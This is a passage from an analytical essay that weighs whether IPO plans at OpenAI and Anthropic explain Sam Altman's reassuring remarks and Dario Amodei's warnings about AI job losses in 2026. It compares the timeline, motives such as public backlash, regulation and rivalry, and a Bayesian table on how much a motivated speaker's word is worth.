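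OpenAI then fell behind. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reports that by the end of June the company was considering a delay to 2027 because Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. In August, finance chief Sarah Friar told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reports that its president, Greg Brockman, also said in November that the company expected to be ready in 2027.

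On 1 December EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) narrowed this to the first half of 2027. Meanwhile, OpenAI was trying to raise money privately. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it expected, and it cut the targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the shares sold for $83 each and opened at $111.50, which briefly made the company worth more than $2 trillion.

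### Why Anthropic kept warning

If an approaching share sale makes executives more cheerful about jobs, Anthropic should have been at its most cheerful between June and November. The record looks different:

| 2026 | Share sales | Statements about jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | | Amodei says automation can multiply output, but that AI may be moving too fast |
| 25 May | | Olah sees a "real possibility" of displacement at very large scale |
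| 26 May | Both companies reportedly preparing | Altman expects no jobs apocalypse |
| 1 June | Anthropic files confidentially | Altman tells CNBC he is "not sure" |
| 8 June | OpenAI's filing becomes public | |
| 10 June | | Anthropic publishes plans for dealing with job losses |
| July | | McCrory sees no significant effect so far |
| September | OpenAI seeks $30 billion privately | Anthropic publishes scenarios for US jobs |
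| October | Anthropic publishes its S-1 | Altman expects AI to take over "wide swaths" of current jobs |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading | |
| 1 December | OpenAI expects to list by mid-2027 | |

Nine days after the filing, Anthropic announced policy proposals and an initial $200 million for research into AI's effects on jobs and the economy, according to *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026). In an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that there was "a decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss despite everyone's efforts, and that this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". He denied being a "prophet of doom" and said he had given his warnings so that governments and companies could prepare.

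His proposals included wage insurance, which makes up part of the lost pay when people have to take a lower-paid job, and tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he thought a universal basic income might be necessary, which governments could fund by taxing "relevant companies" or capital gains. This seems unlikely to be an attempt to please shareholders, since they would pay both taxes.

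The September scenarios covered three levels of disruption. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reported on them under a headline with a four-year deadline. Six days after the shares began trading, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) again reported Amodei's warning about entry-level office jobs, though the remark may be older. In early December, Amodei said that employment risks might limit how fast the United States deploys AI, but he opposed a unilateral pause by the American industry, according to *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (EconoTimes, 2026).

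Lichtenberg presents McCrory's essay, which appeared during these events, as a rebuttal of Amodei, but the two were mostly talking about different periods. McCrory described the labour market so far and looked one year ahead, while Amodei's forecast of May 2025 runs to May 2030. Unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June 2026, so the forecast was far from coming true, but there was still time for it to do so. If Anthropic had wanted to give investors one reassuring message, it would presumably have asked Amodei, its chief executive, to repeat what McCrory, its economist, was saying.

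If an IPO explains both reassurance at OpenAI and alarm at Anthropic, it could explain any combination of statements, so it gives no reason to expect the one that occurred. It could be argued that warnings help to sell Anthropic's shares. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that the founders told investors they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers.

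### Did the softening begin before the IPO plans?

Altman was optimistic about new work long before any stock market listing. *AI's big messaging pivot*, an essay on Noahpinion by the economics writer Noah Smith about Altman's posts in early May, calls the shift in messaging "more evolution than revolution". Smith goes back further than most critics, tracing the change from Altman's 2014 warning of "a new idle class" to his statement by 2024 that he had "no fear that we'll run out of things to do". Altman's dated statements support Smith on this point.

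The change in emphasis came later, between December 2025 and May 2026. Companies usually prepare for an IPO for many months before they file, so OpenAI may well have been planning one throughout. The dates therefore don't disprove the accusation against Altman, but they don't fit it very well either. In March 2026, at a summit held by the investment company BlackRock, he was gloomier about workers than he had been in December. In October, while OpenAI was struggling to raise money, he predicted that AI would take over large parts of many jobs. If he had been adjusting his forecasts to suit investors, he would probably have been more optimistic about jobs on both occasions.

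### What investors would want to hear

Investors have reasons to want to hear that AI will eliminate jobs, whereas the theory assumes they prefer to hear that jobs are safe. Suppose they pay $1 trillion for an AI company and expect annual profits of 4 per cent, or $40 billion. If a fifth of its revenue is profit, it needs annual sales of $200 billion. If customers spend a dollar on AI for every four dollars they gain from it, they must gain $800 billion a year. They could do this by eliminating eight million jobs that cost $100,000 a year each, or by keeping everyone and producing more. Job cuts are easier to put in a sales presentation, because employers already know what they spend on wages.

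Smith makes the same point less politely, writing that talk of replacing humanity might appeal to investors "salivating over the dream of eliminating labor costs". Gizmodo's writer also thought the old warnings had brought in money. If they are right, Altman was giving up a useful pitch to investors when he spoke in Sydney.

A public backlash would also cost investors money. If there were a one-in-five chance of angry voters bringing in rules that halved the value of this $1 trillion company, investors should pay $100 billion less for it. A chief executive who halved that risk by sounding kinder would add $50 billion to the company's value. The company can therefore gain in the same share sale from promising to replace workers or from promising not to.

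Anthropic evidently thought investors should know about the backlash. Before the company published its S-1, CNBC's unnamed sources expected it to list public hostility as an important risk, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*. Such a listing is weak evidence that investors were worried, because companies list every danger they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. Ortutay found 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page document. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that they included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and harm to Amodei's own reputation.

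The best evidence that a share sale can change a company's language comes from the same document. After reading it closely, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic was trying to sound as much as possible like a normal company and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He was writing mainly about the danger of losing control of AI rather than jobs. Still, if selling shares made Anthropic more guarded about extinction, it could make OpenAI more guarded about unemployment.

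Investors' behaviour offers a rough test of whether the share sale explains Altman's remarks. They bought a record amount of shares in Anthropic, whose message was gloomier, and hesitated over OpenAI. This does not show that investors prefer warnings, because Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on revenue by August and OpenAI's losses were widening. But Anthropic's warnings evidently did not prevent a successful IPO, so Altman did not need to drop his own to have one.

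### Altman's own explanation

A week after Sydney, Altman objected to forecasts of mass job loss because of the message they sent, not because of the evidence. When Faber asked him on CNBC about the public backlash against AI, Altman said people believed AI might cure diseases but wanted to know what their own role would be. He said the industry had told them that 50 or 90 per cent of jobs would go, that AI would be smarter than them at everything, and that they would get some basic income. He called this "horrible" and "a terrible message".

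He imagined the public also hearing the message as coming from a company that might destroy all the jobs and expected to become "the most valuable company in the world". In his view, the same pitch that might excite an investor repelled everyone else.

This complaint is about how the forecasts sound, and a forecast can be true even if it makes a terrible message. Altman did give evidence in the same interview, including hiring at companies that used AI heavily. But he was openly concerned with public opinion, which explains his tone more simply than a hidden plan to please shareholders. He also said that people were "right to be anxious" and that society ought to have "antibodies" against very rapid change, so he wasn't dismissing the backlash as ignorance.

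### Hostility, regulation, rivalry and evidence

Smith thinks public hostility gave AI executives good reason to change their sales pitch. He says nearly every recent poll showed Americans turning strongly against AI, especially independent voters. He summarised the industry's old message as a promise to put you "and your descendants on welfare forever". His explanation fits the timing well, because hostility was growing through the spring, and it fits what Altman told Faber.

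Hostile voters can bring regulation. By early May, President Trump was reportedly considering a government review of new models before release, and senators had proposed studying whether to nationalise AI companies. Smith cites Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, who said that nationalisation might become "potentially imperative" if AI displaced large parts of the workforce and a few companies came to run most of the economy. An executive who forecasts that outcome strengthens the case for nationalising his own company. This gives Altman a stronger reason to be reassuring than a one-off share sale does, but it does not explain the behaviour of Amodei, who was asking for compulsory safety tests and new taxes.

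Rivalry explains the difference between the companies better than the other motives do, because it gives one company a reason to move away from the other, while a motive they share should push both in the same direction. Smith suggests that OpenAI, having lost ground to Anthropic, saw a chance to present itself as the maker of tools that help people at work, against a competitor that seemed to want to replace them. In Sydney, Altman did contrast his position with what "some of the companies in our space" were saying. But Smith offers this motive only as a possibility, and no document or witness has confirmed it.

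OpenAI and Anthropic differ less in their spending than in their public statements. OpenAI's foundation had announced $250 million to help workers through disruption, according to Gizmodo, slightly more than Anthropic's initial $200 million. Both sums are tiny compared with the companies' values, but OpenAI's suggests that people there still thought the risk was worth preparing for.

New evidence is still a good explanation for Altman's admission that he had been wrong about the pace. The large job losses he says he expected had not happened, and McCrory, who was well placed to see them in Anthropic's data, could not find them either. New evidence explains his confidence in his forecast less well, because he already knew in 2025 about most of the reasons he gave for it.

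These explanations are compatible. Most likely, Altman could be reassuring because the expected job losses had not appeared, public hostility gave him a reason to be, and competition with Anthropic affected how he phrased his remarks. The IPO may have added to the pressure, since it makes a chief executive's reputation more valuable, but the public record can be explained without it.

### Why a motive would not settle the question

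Altman's reasons for giving the interview do not affect the evidence from payroll records and tests of AI. If an email emerged in which he told his staff to stop frightening investors about jobs, it would damage his credibility but not change the number of junior analysts in work.

A motive affects only how much his word is worth. Imagine someone who thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that no jobs apocalypse is coming, and who believes Altman has private information about it. How far his reassurance should move that person depends on how likely he would be to offer it in each case:

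| | Chance he reassures if no apocalypse is coming | Chance he reassures if one is coming | Chance of no apocalypse, after hearing him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly candid | 90% | 30% | 92% |
| Strong motive to reassure | 90% | 80% | 82% |
| Would say it regardless | 90% | 90% | 80% |

In the first row, for example, the calculation is 0.8 × 0.9 ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3). As the motive becomes stronger, his statement changes the listener's estimate less, until in the last row it has no effect and the estimate stays at 80 per cent. The figure would fall below 80 only if Altman were *more* likely to reassure people when he knew that trouble was coming. A company with something to hide might conceivably do that, but accusing him of it is much more serious than saying he wants a good share price, and Rogelberg's article contains no such accusation.

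Amodei's warnings are also weaker evidence if they make Anthropic look responsible or its technology look powerful, but that would not make the jobs he is worried about any safer.
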